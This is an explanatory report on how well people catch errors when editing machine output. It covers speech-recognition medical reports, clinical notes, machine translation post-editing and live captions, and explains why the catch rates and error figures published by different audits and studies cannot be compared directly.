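# How reliably people catch errors when they edit machine output

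## What does it mean to catch errors in a machine draft?

Editing machine output means correcting a text that software has drafted so that people can rely on it. Software now drafts many medical reports, translations and television captions. A person then corrects the draft before other people read it or, in live captioning, just as it reaches the screen. Hospitals, translation agencies and broadcasters count on this step to remove the software's mistakes. Researchers have measured how well it does so, but mostly within their own fields and with their own measures, so the same percentage can mean quite different things in two studies.

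### How the job changed

Radiologists interpret scans and X-rays and report the findings to the doctor who asked for them. Before speech recognition software, they dictated their reports and typists wrote them out. Brady (2018), in *Radiology reporting*, recalls that typists often did the proofreading and might come to know how a particular radiologist talked. Typists also made mistakes. In one sample Brady cites, radiologists had to edit 33.8% of typed reports before approving them, and 5.6% of reports needed changes that mattered for the patient.

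Speech recognition replaced the typist in many departments. Radiologists now correct the software's text themselves. This is called self-editing, and it means that the person who dictated the draft is the only one who checks it. Hospitals save on typing, but Brady cites estimates that the extra work can lengthen the time needed to report a study by 20 to 30%. Some hospitals have kept professional typists, who edit the software's draft before the physician reviews and signs it. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) call this back-end speech recognition in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*.

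For translators, the new task is post-editing, which means correcting a machine translation. O'Brien (2022), in *How to deal with errors in machine translation*, breaks it into five steps: understanding the source sentence, understanding the machine translation, identifying what is wrong with it, deciding how to fix it, and making the fix. Under post-editing guidelines, translators should also reuse as much of the machine's wording as they can. Many are tempted to delete a poor sentence and start again, but that goes against the guidelines.

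Live captioning moved from stenographers, who took speech down in a phonetic shorthand, to respeakers, who repeat what they hear to speech-recognition software and correct its output. *Fit for What Purpose?* (Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen, 2025) reports that captions from software alone are now replacing both. AI-Media, a large captioning company, made most of its live captions by respeaking until 2023. Two years later, an estimated 80% were automatic captions that nobody corrects. The people who still work on captions may end up revising the software's text directly. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) tested a prototype in which people correct automatic captions together during a live stream. Deaf and hard-of-hearing readers rated the understandability of the corrected captions positively, but the editing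 was demanding.

These editors check drafts against different things. A translator can normally reread the source text on the same screen, and a hospital typist can replay the recording. A radiologist editing their own report has the images and a memory of what they meant to say. A captioner heard the sentence once, a few seconds ago, and is already listening to the next.

### Catch rate and residual error

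The catch rate is the share of errors in a draft that the editor finds and correctly fixes. Both halves of the definition matter: an editor who notices a wrong dose and replaces it with another wrong dose has not caught the error. A residual error is one still present in the text after editing. Some residual errors were never in the draft at all, because editors make mistakes of their own. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a typist who turned "him" into "hom" while correcting a note. The relation is therefore:

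**residual errors = errors in the draft × (1 − catch rate) + errors the editor introduces**

Suppose that speech recognition gets 98% of words right. Brady points out that this still leaves 10 errors in a 500-word report, so a 600-word report would start with 12. If the editor fixes eight of them, misses four and adds one typing mistake, the finished report has 12 × (1 − 2/3) + 1 = 5 residual errors, and 99.2% of its words are right. That percentage is high mostly because the draft was already 98% right, even though the editor missed a third of the errors.

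In the same example, a researcher who had only the error totals before and after editing would underestimate the catch rate. Errors fell from 12 to 5, a net reduction of 58%, but the editor caught 67% of the original errors and introduced a new one. The two figures are close when the editor introduces few errors.

Editors leave some errors uncorrected because their instructions allow it. Translation clients sometimes order "light" post-editing, in which editors usually have to make sure the meaning is correct but need not correct the style. "Full" post-editing is meant to match the quality of a human translation. O'Brien doubts that anyone can clearly separate the two. Live captioners are normally told to correct only errors that lose information or distort the meaning. If a researcher counts every missing comma as a missed error, captioners will have a low catch rate even if they followed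 their instructions exactly.

### Errors that show and errors that do not

A fluency error makes the text read badly. One of O'Brien's examples has a cat who "scratches anyone which tries to touch" her kittens, and a reader can see from the text alone that "which" should be "who". An accuracy error gives the wrong meaning but may still read well. In one note that Zhou and colleagues examined, a physician had dictated that there was an obstruction of the bile duct, and the software inserted "no". The resulting sentence is grammatical and medically plausible, so a reader can tell that it is false only by going back to the recording, the scan or the patient.

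Many errors fall somewhere in between. Another note listed a patient as having a "grown mass" where the physician had said "groin mass". The phrase is odd enough to stop an attentive reader, but the person who signed the note evidently missed it. Omissions are harder still to catch. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations, observes that the editor has to recognise what is absent, with no faulty word on the page to correct.

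How visible an error is and how much harm it can do are separate matters. A serious error is one that could change how a reader understands or acts on the text, but each field draws the boundary in its own place:

- Zhou and colleagues call an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change a note's interpretation and so affect the patient's care. They include indirect effects, such as billing mistakes and trouble in court. Two physicians who judged the errors independently agreed in 85.7% of cases.
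- Ringler, Goss and Bartholmai, in *Syntactic and Semantic Errors in Radiology Reports Associated With Speech Recognition Software*, use "material" for errors that the proofreaders believed would alter the interpretation of a report.
- In live captioning the usual scoring scheme, the NER model, reserves "serious" for errors that introduce misleading but credible information. Errors that merely confuse the viewer or lose information are "standard", and errors that do not affect comprehension are "minor".

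The captioning definition is the narrowest. A dose too garbled to be mistaken for a real one would be a standard error in a caption, but might well count as clinically significant in a hospital note. The weights also differ. The NER model deducts 1 point for a serious error, 0.5 for a standard one and 0.25 for a minor one. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) gives minor errors a weight of 1, major errors 5 and critical errors 25. One error of the most serious kind therefore weighs as much as four minor ones in captioning and twenty-five in that translation study.

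### Why published percentages do not compare

Even when researchers agree on what counts as an error, they use different denominators. Some report errors per 100 words, some the share of documents with at least one error, and some the share of errors that the editor fixed. These measures can give very different results for the same edited drafts.

In a simplified example, a department produces 100 reports of 200 words each, 20,000 words in all. The drafts contain 300 errors. The editors fix 200, miss 100 and introduce no new ones. The error rate falls from 1.5 to 0.5 per 100 words, and the catch rate is 200/300, or 67%.

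The share of reports with an error depends on how the errors are spread, so it can't be calculated from these numbers alone. If errors fall at random, with an average of *r* per report, the share of reports with at least one is about 1 − e^(−r), where e is roughly 2.718. Editing lowers *r* from 3 to 1, so the share falls from 95% to 63%. If instead the errors come five to a report, and editors fix all of them in 40 reports and none in the other 20, the share falls from 60% to 20%.

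| Way of counting | Drafts | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 words | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Reports with at least one error, errors scattered at random | 95% | 63% |
| Reports with at least one error, errors in bunches of five | 60% | 20% |
| Share of errors fixed (catch rate) | – | 67% |

The editors had removed two thirds of the errors, but a reader who learned only that faulty reports fell from 95% to 63% would probably conclude that they had removed about a third. Longer documents also look worse on this measure, even if the editing is just as good. At the same final error rate, reports of 400 words would average two remaining errors each, and 86% of them would contain at least one.

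Specialists also confuse the number of errors with the share of documents that contain them. O'Kane and colleagues, citing Zhou and colleagues, write that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In Zhou and colleagues' paper, those figures are the shares of notes with at least one such error, and the number of errors fell more steeply.

Captioning researchers also count errors per minute. In *The accuracy of automatic and human live captions in English*, Romero-Fresco and Fresno report a 2020 comparison in which automatic captions averaged 22 errors a minute. Speech in two of the three clips ran at around 180 words a minute, and at that speed 22 errors a minute is roughly 12 per 100 words. The same captions scored 96.3% for accuracy, which a reader used to hospital studies would take to mean fewer than 4 errors per 100 words. The figures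 differ because the NER score weights errors by severity, and three quarters of these errors were minor and took off only a quarter of a point each.

### Three ways to study editors

The simplest design is an audit of finished texts, in which researchers look for errors that remain in documents editors have already approved. In Ringler and colleagues' audit, 13 trained medical transcriptionists proofread 213,977 signed reports by 147 radiologists over 40 months. Such an audit covers ordinary work done at ordinary speed, but it doesn't record what the editor fixed. If five errors remain, the editor may have caught 95 out of a hundred or missed all five in the draft. An audit therefore measures residual error but cannot give a catch rate. Auditors who see only the finished text will also tend to overlook accuracy errors that read well, for the same reason that the editor did.

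Researchers can get the missing record by comparing the text before and after editing. Zhou and colleagues did this with hospital notes, which they followed from the software through a typist to the signing physician. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* also compared versions, and found fewer major and critical errors in the edited translations than in the raw ones. But the comparison needs an independent standard of what the text should have been. Without one, researchers can see only what the editor changed, because an error the editor missed looks the same in both versions. This limits what they can learn about missed errors from *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining*, a study of the changes made in proofreading German radiology reports.

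Editors also make changes that aren't corrections. In the hospital study, typists made stylistic changes to 83% of the notes and physicians added new information to 27% at signing, so someone has to separate the corrections from the other changes, and that person can make mistakes too. When Zhou and colleagues compared two annotators' work on 33 notes, the annotators had marked 329 errors between them, and both had found only 171 of these. Most of the disagreement was over trivial words, but the count of errors in a draft is still an estimate, and so is any catch rate calculated from it.

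Researchers can put errors into a draft on purpose so that they know exactly what there is to catch. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) did this in *QE4PE*, adding 13 critical errors to machine translations before professionals edited them. With so few errors, a single lucky catch raises an editor's catch rate by almost eight percentage points. The larger worry is that the errors are artificial. A negated statement or an inverted number may be harder to spot than the average machine error, and a corrupted acronym easier, so it is difficult to know whether the result overstates or understates how often editors catch real errors. The translators also worked in an artificial setting, a research interface that logged their keystrokes and had no spell-checker or glossary. People who know that researchers are watching may read more closely than usual, although the missing tools could make them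 catch fewer errors.

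## How many dictation errors remain in signed medical reports?

Most of what researchers know about errors in dictated reports comes from audits of finished text. The largest was at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group whose radiologists edited their own speech-recognition drafts before signing them. Ringler and colleagues found at least one error in 9.7% of the signed reports and a material error in 1.9%. Other hospitals have found much higher rates. Some of that difference must come from how well the reports were edited, but much of it comes from how each study counted errors.

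### The Mayo Clinic audit

From January 2011 to April 2014, transcriptionists at the clinic proofread a random 5% of each radiologist's reports every month, ignoring punctuation. A report with several errors counted once, under its worst error, so the audit measures the share of reports with errors, not the total number of errors. Of the 213,977 sampled reports, 20,759 had an error, and 3,992 of those had a material error. Since the sample was 5% of all reports, the radiologists probably signed about 80,000 reports with a material error over the 40 months, or about 2,000 a month.

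It isn't entirely clear what "material" meant, because the paper defines it in two ways. In the abstract, a material error is one that would alter the interpretation of the report, but in the methods section it is one whose intended meaning the transcriptionist could not readily work out from the rest of the report. Some errors meet only one definition. If the software drops "no" from "no fracture" and nothing else in the report contradicts the result, the interpretation changes, but a proofreader has no reason to suspect an error. A garbled phrase in a passing remark may be hard to work out without affecting the interpretation. The paper mentions no check against the recordings or the scans, so the 1.9% probably leaves out many errors that read well and is safer to treat as a minimum.

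The remaining 16,767 faulty reports had only immaterial errors. The worst error was a misspelling in 10,151 of them and a missing or extra word in the rest. Misspellings are a little surprising in dictated text, because speech recognition picks whole words from a vocabulary. Ringler and colleagues suggest that many radiologists preferred typing to dictating. If so, editors introduced many of the errors in these reports themselves while typing.

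Error rates differed greatly by type of report. Reports on cross-sectional scans (CT and MRI, which image the body in slices) were 3.4 times as likely to contain an error as reports on plain X-rays. Their odds of containing an error (the share of reports with an error divided by the share without) were 3.72 times as high. If neither figure is adjusted for other factors, they imply error rates of roughly 3 to 4% for X-ray reports and 12% for cross-sectional ones. The odds were also 1.91 times as high for reports on procedures as for diagnostic reports, and 1.55 times as high for second readings of scans from other hospitals as for readings of the clinic's own scans.

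Ringler and colleagues suspected that length explained some of this, but they did not measure it. A health service audit in Grampian, Scotland, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Long reports prone to speech recognition errors*, found more errors in long reports with many findings. In the Basel study of proofreading, *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining*, an average of 6.4 words changed between the trainee's version of a CT report and the final one, compared with 0.2 words for an X-ray. Length alone may explain these differences, since in the hospital notes that Zhou and colleagues studied, longer notes had no more errors per 100 words than short ones, either in the draft or after editing.

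The error rate at Mayo fell over the 40 months "by 4.3%". The paper doesn't specify whether this means 4.3 percentage points or 4.3% of the starting rate. The first would be a substantial improvement, perhaps from 12% to 8%, while the second would be small, from something like 9.9% to 9.5%. New microphones made no clear difference. Ringler and colleagues think regular feedback from the audit may have helped, but every radiologist was in the programme, so there was no comparison group.

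### Smaller audits with higher rates

At Thomas Jefferson University Hospital in Philadelphia, Ronald Dolin and colleagues read 395 reports that 41 senior radiologists had signed in February and March 2006. They found 239 errors in 146 (37%) of the reports, and only one radiologist had no errors. Nearly half of the errors were missing or extra words that didn't change the meaning.

Dolin classed 40 of the 239 errors, or 17%, as significant. Twenty-two radiologists had made at least one significant error, so between 22 and 40 of the signed reports, or 6 to 10%, must have contained one. *Speech recognition technology shows double-digit error rate*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, mistakes the share of errors for the share of reports when it opens by saying that almost one in five signed reports had a significant error. Dolin alone decided which errors were significant, and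 some listeners at the conference where he presented the work thought his standard was too narrow.

Nuance, which sold the software, objected to the finding that 37% of reports contained errors. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Significant errors appear in voice recognition reports*, Nuance's Peter Durlach estimated that the average report had 50 words, which gave 19,750 words across the 395 reports and an error rate of 1.2%. He was right that errors in 37% of reports don't mean that 37% of words were wrong. But the 239 errors were those left after radiologists had corrected the drafts, so 1.2% doesn't measure the software's accuracy. Durlach also said the product was 97% accurate. If that had held for these reports, about 3 words in 100 would have been wrong in the drafts and 1.2 in the signed versions, so the radiologists would have removed about 60% of the errors. Nobody measured either error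 rate directly, so the 60% is at best a guess.

A similar audit at the University of Michigan counted only errors that could convey incorrect or confusing information, and still found them in nearly a quarter of reports. Leslie Quint and colleagues examined 256 CT reports that doctors had used in weekly meetings about patients with chest cancers. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists underestimate overlooked SR report errors*, 59 of the reports contained a total of 96 such errors. The article gives this as 22%, though 59 out of 256 is 23%. Wrong words were the most common error, followed by nonsensical phrases and then missing words. Eighteen of the errors were in the "impression", the section that gives the radiologist's conclusions.

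At Cork University Hospital in Ireland, radiologists reviewed 350 CT reports on cancer patients after colleagues noticed obvious mistakes. They found errors in 12% of the reports and errors that could significantly alter a patient's treatment in 3%. Most of the serious errors were omissions. In one case, the word "no" was missing, so the report wrongly described significantly enlarged lymph nodes in the pelvis. AuntMinnieEurope's *Error rate analysis proves vital to improve speech recognition* contradicts itself on the trend, reporting in one paragraph that the error rate was constant from 2008 to 2011 and in another that it fell from 14% to 3%.

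The University of Maryland audit had the highest error rate of all. It covered a random sample of almost 18,000 reports, 5% of three years' output. According to AuntMinnie's *Factors affecting error rate in speech recognition dictation*, only 31.6% of the reports were free of errors, and 15% had an error that could have altered the clinical meaning.

| Audit | Signed reports examined | With any error | With a serious error, as the auditors defined it |
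|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic, 2011–2014 | 213,977, random | 9.7% | 1.9% |
| Thomas Jefferson, 2006 | 395, consecutive | 37% | 6–10% |
| Michigan, 2006–2008 | 256, cancer CT | not counted | 23% |
| Cork, 2008–2011 | 350, cancer CT | 12% | 3% |
| Maryland, three years | almost 18,000, random | 68% | 15% |

The gap between Maryland and Mayo, at least in the overall rate, comes mostly from different definitions of an error. The Maryland auditors counted punctuation and formatting, which the Mayo transcriptionists ignored. They also defined serious errors more broadly. Health Imaging's *RSNA*, a report from the conference where they presented the study, lists misspellings among the "potentially confusing" errors, and misspellings were the largest group. Mayo normally classed misspellings as immaterial.

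Differences in definition don't explain Michigan's 23% as easily, because Quint's group set out to count only errors that mattered. The sample explains part of it, since these were long CT reports on complicated patients, while the Mayo sample included plain X-rays. But even Mayo's cross-sectional reports seem to have had a rate of only about 12% for errors of every kind, many of them trivial. The auditors' access to the scans may matter more. Quint reviewed the reports along with the scans, and could catch a left lung that should have been a right one or a measurement that pointed to the wrong image. A transcriptionist who reads "left" in an otherwise consistent report has no reason to question it.

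The age of the reports also matters. The three American hospitals whose dictation software is known all used versions of PowerScribe, but the Jefferson and Michigan reports were up to eight years older than the latest ones at Mayo. In the meantime, the software had presumably improved and radiologists had had more practice with it. None of these auditors measured the errors in the drafts, so it is impossible to say how much this contributed. Mayo's radiologists may also have read more carefully because they worked under a permanent audit.

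The UK's Royal College of Radiologists publishes an audit template for hospitals, *Voice Recognition System Report Accuracy*, by Duncan, McGurk and colleagues. Its targets are errors in fewer than 5% of reports and no major errors. None of the five hospitals met the first target over its whole sample. The second target is weaker than it sounds, because the template defines a major error as one where the report makes no sense, and a report that has lost a "no" usually still makes sense.

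The audits differ on whether reports read by two radiologists contain fewer errors. In Michigan, 18% of the reports signed by both a trainee and a senior radiologist contained a significant error, against 24% of those signed by a senior alone. In Cork, 60% of all errors were in reports with two readers. Maria Twomey, who led the Cork audit, thought that the senior doctors were probably changing the trainee's text without proofreading their changes. But the article doesn't give the share of all reports that had two readers. If it was also about 60%, the second reader made no difference. Twomey also found that radiologists had finalised two thirds of the faulty reports between 4 and 6 p.m., but the article doesn't give the share of all reports finalised in those hours, which may also be large.

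### What radiologists believe about their own reports

While the Michigan audit was under way, Quint's group asked all 106 senior radiologists in the department to estimate what percentage of its signed reports contained transcription errors that could confuse or mislead a reader. Of the 88 who replied, 55 (63%) put the rate at 10% or less, including 35 who put it at 5% or less. Only eight chose 20 to 30%, the range that included the audit's figure.

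The comparison is a little unfair to the radiologists, because the question covered everything the department produced and the audit covered long CT reports. Mayo found that errors of any kind were roughly a third as common in plain X-ray reports as in CT reports. If the same ratio held for significant errors, about 7% of the department's X-ray reports would have them. If half the department's reports were X-rays, the overall rate would then be 15%, and the 20 radiologists who answered "10 to 20%" would have been right. The rate would drop to 10% only if four fifths of the reports were X-rays. Most of the 55 were therefore probably too optimistic, but by less than it appears from the headline figures.

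They were even more optimistic about their own work. While 63% thought the department's error rate was below 10%, 79% thought their own was, and 56% put their own below 5%. The audit had too few reports per person to check individual estimates, but one radiologist reviewed 100 of his own reports, chosen at random, and found significant errors in 25. Quint told AuntMinnie that colleagues at other hospitals had written to her about similar rates in their departments.

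### From draft to signature in 217 notes

Unlike the hospital auditors, Zhou and colleagues had every version of each note: the software's draft, the typist's correction and the version the physician signed. They studied 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016 at two health care organisations, one in Boston and one in Colorado. The physicians came from at least 35 specialties, and the notes were hospital discharge summaries, office visit notes and surgical notes.

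The researchers made their own transcript of each recording to use as the standard. A student listened to the recording repeatedly and at different speeds, and consulted the patient's record when a word was hard to make out. The student could also refer to the typist's version, so a few of the typist's mistakes may have carried over into the transcript. Annotators then compared each version of the note with this transcript.

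| | Software draft | After the typist | After the physician | Typists' catch rate | Physicians' catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 | 94% | 29% |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 | 91% | 49% |

The catch rates in the table are calculated from the error totals. The typists' rate is 1 − 461/8,161, or 94%. The physicians could catch only the 461 errors the typists had left, so their rate is 1 − 328/461, or 29%. These rates are net of any new errors introduced during editing, so the true catch rates will be slightly higher. Together, typists and physicians removed 96% of all errors and 96% of the significant ones.

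The typists and physicians edited very different drafts, so the threefold difference in their catch rates is not a fair measure of their relative skill. In the typists' draft, 7.4 words in 100 were wrong, many of them absurdly so. The physicians' draft had 0.4 errors per 100 words, all of which a professional had already missed. Many of these were trivial, and busy physicians may have seen no point in fixing them. They caught a larger share of the errors that mattered, 20 of 41, though with so few errors the share could easily have been a third or two thirds.

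Physicians fixed 19 of the 31 nonsensical substitutions that had got past the typists, but only 41 of the 174 omissions. They fixed nine of 15 errors in medication, three of 21 in diagnoses and none of 15 in the findings of physical examinations. In one software draft, the abbreviation for "as needed" was missing from an instruction for the painkiller oxycodone. Neither the typist nor the physician caught the omission, so the signed note had the patient taking the drug every four hours.

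Physicians' catch rates also varied a great deal with the type of note:

| Note type | Errors after the typist | Errors after the physician | Physicians' catch rate | Same, for clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 195 | 163 | 16% | 54% (13 to 6) |
| Office notes | 128 | 53 | 59% | 47% (17 to 9) |
| Operative notes | 138 | 112 | 19% | 45% (11 to 6) |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 239 errors for office notes after the typist. The table here uses 128, the number that brings the three types to the total of 461.)

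Physicians corrected a much larger share of errors in office notes than in discharge summaries, but nearly all the extra corrections were of minor errors. They fixed 60% of minor errors in office notes and 14% in discharge summaries. The rates in the last column hardly differ between the types of report, and the difference amounts to one or two errors. An overall catch rate can therefore be a poor guide to how many dangerous errors an editor finds.

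Typists also varied in how many errors they missed. At one of the two organisations, they reduced errors in the drafts from 7.6 per 100 words to 0.3, while at the other they reduced them from 6.6 to 0.7. Physicians at both removed about another 0.1 errors per 100 words.

Some physicians may not have read their notes at all. When typists can't make out a word, they leave a blank with question marks for the physician to fill in. These blanks are hard to miss, but 16 of the 217 signed notes still had them, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. Physicians also signed half of the notes more than 23 hours after the typist returned them, and one after 146 days, by which time the physician was unlikely to remember what they had said.

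After both rounds of editing, 42% of the notes still had an error and 7.8% had a clinically significant one. The second figure is four times Mayo's 1.9%, even though Mayo's radiologists had no typist to help them. The notes were long, averaging about 500 words, and Zhou and colleagues' definition of clinically significant errors included billing and legal risks. Zhou and colleagues also had the recordings. Mayo's rate would probably have been higher if its proofreaders had been able to listen to what the radiologists said.

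Even with the recordings, each of the two annotators missed an average of 22% of the errors that the other found, according to the paper. But only 171 of the 329 errors were found by both, which implies a rate of about 32% if the rest were split evenly between them. If the annotators found every error in the drafts, where errors are easy to see, but missed 30% of those in the edited notes, the typists would have left about 660 errors instead of 461, and their catch rate would drop only from 94% to 92%. The physicians' rate would not change if the annotators missed the same share before and after signing.

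### Evidence since 2024

Mayo's data end in 2014, and Zhou and colleagues' notes date from 2016. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since then, but there are few recent audits of signed reports, and none as large as Mayo's that clearly concerns dictation. Reviewers still rely on the old figures. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a 2026 review, puts the share of radiology reports with errors at 22% to nearly 50%, and the lower figure matches the audit Michigan published in 2008.

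Two large recent counts come from China. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two senior radiologists checked 95,582 reports from the spring of 2025 at a hospital in Kunming. Junior radiologists had drafted the reports and senior radiologists had reviewed them, but 4.6% still contained an error. *RadCLARE* (Pan, Lou and colleagues, 2025) found errors in 4.2% of 571,264 finalised reports in Wuhan. The rate again differed by type of imaging, at 1.7% for X-rays, 4.3% for CT and 7.6% for MRI.

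Neither paper states that the reports were dictated, so these figures are not good evidence of progress from Mayo's 9.7%. The types of error also differ. Those in Kunming included conclusions that contradicted the description of the scan, which are often mistakes in thinking rather than transcription. The Wuhan rate of 4.2% comes from detection software and is hard to reconcile with the paper's own manual check. At that rate, about 42 in 1,000 randomly chosen reports would contain errors, but radiologists found 506 errors in 1,000 reports from the same period, of which the software detected 437.

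The Kunming study gives some evidence of how reliable auditors are. Before the two seniors discussed their differences, each had passed roughly a fifth of the reports that the other had marked as faulty, which is close to what Zhou and colleagues reported for their annotators. In a separate test, three other radiologists searched 300 reports, each containing an error. They found and correctly classified 67%, 53% and 45% of the errors, in order of experience. These percentages understate how many errors they noticed, since they will have noticed some that they misclassified. Even so, they missed many errors when finding them was their only task, so any audit that relies on one reading of each report will undercount.

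RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports* describes a check of 55,339 chest X-ray reports from a New York hospital. Two language models screened the reports for four kinds of error, and 606 reports were flagged by both. Two radiologists then read 200 of these and agreed that 99 contained the flagged error. If the same proportion held for all 606, about 300 reports were faulty, or 0.5% of those screened. This is a minimum, because it leaves out every other kind of error and everything that either model missed.

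In a small laboratory study, *That Would Have Been Bad*, Clark, Owen and colleagues (2025) filmed ten radiologists from the Welsh health service, half of them trainees, as they each dictated and edited reports for 30 minutes. The radiologists made 217 corrections, 101 while dictating and 116 afterwards, and left 25 errors in the finished reports, so they caught about nine errors in ten. One radiologist found on the final read that the software had dropped a "no", which made the report describe healthy lymph nodes as diseased.

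The researchers offer these numbers as illustration, not as statistics. Many of the corrections were of the radiologists' own slips, such as naming the wrong side, not the software's. Nearly all the scans were X-rays, which had the fewest errors in every audit that compared scan types, and no phone calls interrupted the sessions. Individual results differed widely. Two radiologists left no errors and one left ten of the 25. One of the remaining errors was "mildly" where the radiologist had said "markedly".

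## How many translation errors do post-editors leave in?

In one controlled study, professional translators fixed only 44% of the serious errors that researchers had put into a draft, even with the source text beside it. Editors at a commercial translation service removed about 85% of all errors. The two figures are compatible, mainly because most of the errors at the translation service were easy to see.

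### Thirteen seeded errors

The 44% comes from QE4PE, in which Sarti and colleagues had professionals edit machine translations from English into Italian and Dutch. The texts were medical abstracts and social media posts, translated by NLLB 3.3B, an open-source model from 2022. The researchers picked documents that the model had translated neither very well nor very badly, so the editors had plenty to correct.

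Twenty-four translators edited the same texts, about 6,800 English words each. They worked in four groups of six, with three translators for each language. One group saw plain drafts. The other groups saw the same drafts with suspect words highlighted, and each group had a different kind of highlighting:

- words that at least two of three other professionals had changed when they edited the texts beforehand
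- words that XCOMET, a model trained on human annotations of translation errors, predicted were wrong
- words about which the translation model itself had been uncertain.

The researchers had timed everyone on a practice task so that each group had a fast, an average and a slow translator for each language.

The six editors in the unaided group each had 13 seeded errors to fix, or 78 in total. They fixed 34 (44%). The three groups with highlights fixed 63%, 60% and 60%, and the last column below pools their results.

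| Seeded error | Fixed by unaided editors | Fixed by editors with highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Added words that are not in the source | 100% | 78% |
| Title translated literally | 83% | 100% |
| Wrong number | 67% | 83% |
| Verb with the opposite meaning | 67% | 78% |
| Wrong medical term | 67% | 72% |
| Name translated literally | 50% | 67% |
| Wrong name | 50% | 78% |
| Deleted "no" | 50% | 39% |
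| Two numbers swapped | 17% | 50% |
| Corrupted acronyms (four errors) | 4% | 38% |
| **All 13** | **44%** | **61%** |

The four corrupted acronyms account for much of the low overall rate and for part of the apparent benefit of highlighting. The unaided editors fixed them in only one of 24 attempts, even though the source text showed the right letters. This may be because many acronyms properly change from one language to another, so an unfamiliar one doesn't look wrong. Without the acronyms, the unaided group fixed 61% of the errors and the groups with highlighting fixed 70 to 74%.

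The deleted "no" is more worrying. The English sentence was about a medical study that had found no significant differences in patients' principal diagnoses, and the deletion reversed that finding in the draft. Three of the six unaided editors left the error in, although the English sentence beside it began with "No". Highlighting didn't help, as only five of the 12 editors in the two groups with software-generated highlights restored the word, even though the software had marked the sentence in both languages. A missing word can't be highlighted, so the highlights may have drawn their attention to neighbouring words that were fine.

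The bare research interface probably doesn't fully explain these misses. Three professionals per language had edited the texts beforehand in whatever software they preferred, and the highlights based on their changes covered only about 65% of the seeded errors. Presumably, at least two of the three had left each of the remaining errors unchanged.

### Ordinary errors in the same drafts

Other translators then searched a random sample of 148 segments (a segment is roughly a sentence) for errors of every kind. They compared the raw drafts with each editor's version. These are the average numbers of major errors they found:

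| | Draft | Unaided | Highlights from earlier edits | Highlights from XCOMET | Highlights from model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 55 | 19 | 6 | 28 | 42 |
| Dutch | 39 | 24 | 32 | 30 | 18 |

The unaided Italian editors reduced major errors by 65% and the Dutch editors by 38%, net of any they introduced. Minor errors fell by less than a fifth in both languages. Accuracy errors were again harder to remove. Across both languages, unaided editing reduced major accuracy errors from 58 to 32 (45%) and other major errors from 36 to 11 (69%).

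Highlighting had no consistent effect on these ordinary errors. Four of the six highlighted groups left more major errors than the unaided group in the same language. But each figure is an average of only three people, so one careless or careful translator could change it a lot, and the results don't establish that highlighting does harm. The gain on seeded errors calls for the same caution, because it is based on only six people per group.

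Most of the translators said that the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. One called them "more of an eye distraction". The highlights probably did influence their editing. Italian editors who saw highlights changed 12 to 16% of the text, while those who did not changed 5%. Dutch editors changed about a third less when they had highlights. The translators may have been right that the highlights did not improve the result, given how many ordinary errors remained.

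### The same test on a language model's drafts

NLLB is old by the standards of machine translation, and many drafts now come from large language models. *Smarter edits?* (van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) found a higher catch rate in a smaller test with drafts from xTower, a language model built for translation. Eight professional translators each edited Dutch translations of eight English texts of about 200 words. Each translation contained two seeded critical errors. Each translator edited two texts in each of four conditions, so each condition offered 32 chances to fix an error.

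Without help, the translators fixed 20 of the 32 errors (62.5%). They fixed 90.6% with either of two kinds of highlighting, and 84.4%, or two fewer errors, with highlighting plus suggested corrections. The paper also gives counts of fixed errors that don't match these percentages.

Unaided editors in the two studies did about equally well on comparable errors. The study with the higher unaided rate seeded negations, omissions and serious mistranslations, with no separate category for acronyms, and the unaided QE4PE editors caught 61% of errors when acronyms are excluded. The higher rate therefore doesn't mean that editors catch more when a language model writes the draft.

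The highlighting result is stronger than QE4PE's in one respect, because each translator worked both with and without highlights. But it is a best case, because the software had marked only 10 or 11 of the 16 seeded errors, depending on the method, and the researchers added the missing highlights by hand. If editors catch 90.6% of marked errors and 62.5% of unmarked ones, the software's highlights alone would have given a catch rate of about 80 to 82%. The rate could be lower still if editors who trust the highlights read the rest of the text less closely.

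Five of the eight translators said the highlights had made no difference to the errors they spotted. Seven said the suggested corrections had helped, although they caught slightly fewer errors with the corrections than with highlights alone. An expert rated overall quality much the same in all four conditions. A text can evidently score well and still contain an uncorrected critical error, and translators aren't good judges of what helps them find one.

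### The 85% figure

Comparin and Mendes (2017), in *Using error annotation to evaluate machine translation and human post-editing*, studied ordinary commercial work at Unbabel, which sells machine translation corrected by an online community of editors. Google's system translated travel descriptions and customer service emails from English into Italian. An annotator marked 1,104 errors in the drafts and 170 after the first round of editing, 85% fewer.

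Fluency errors fell by 90%, from 848 to 83, and accuracy errors by 77%, from 236 to 55. As a result, accuracy errors made up 21% of the errors in the drafts but 32% of those that remained. The differences between narrower types are larger:

| Type of error | Draft | After first edit | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word order | 106 | 4 | 96% |
| Articles and other determiners | 237 | 19 | 92% |
| Wrong choice of word | 165 | 37 | 78% |
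| Words left untranslated | 27 | 9 | 67% |
| Capital letters | 52 | 19 | 63% |
| Names | 19 | 15 | 21% |

Editors almost always repaired scrambled sentences, which are hard to miss. They more often left in a wrong word when the sentence was well formed, and they barely reduced the number of wrong names. Capitalization errors also survived even though they are easy to see, perhaps because the editors didn't think fixing them was worth the time.

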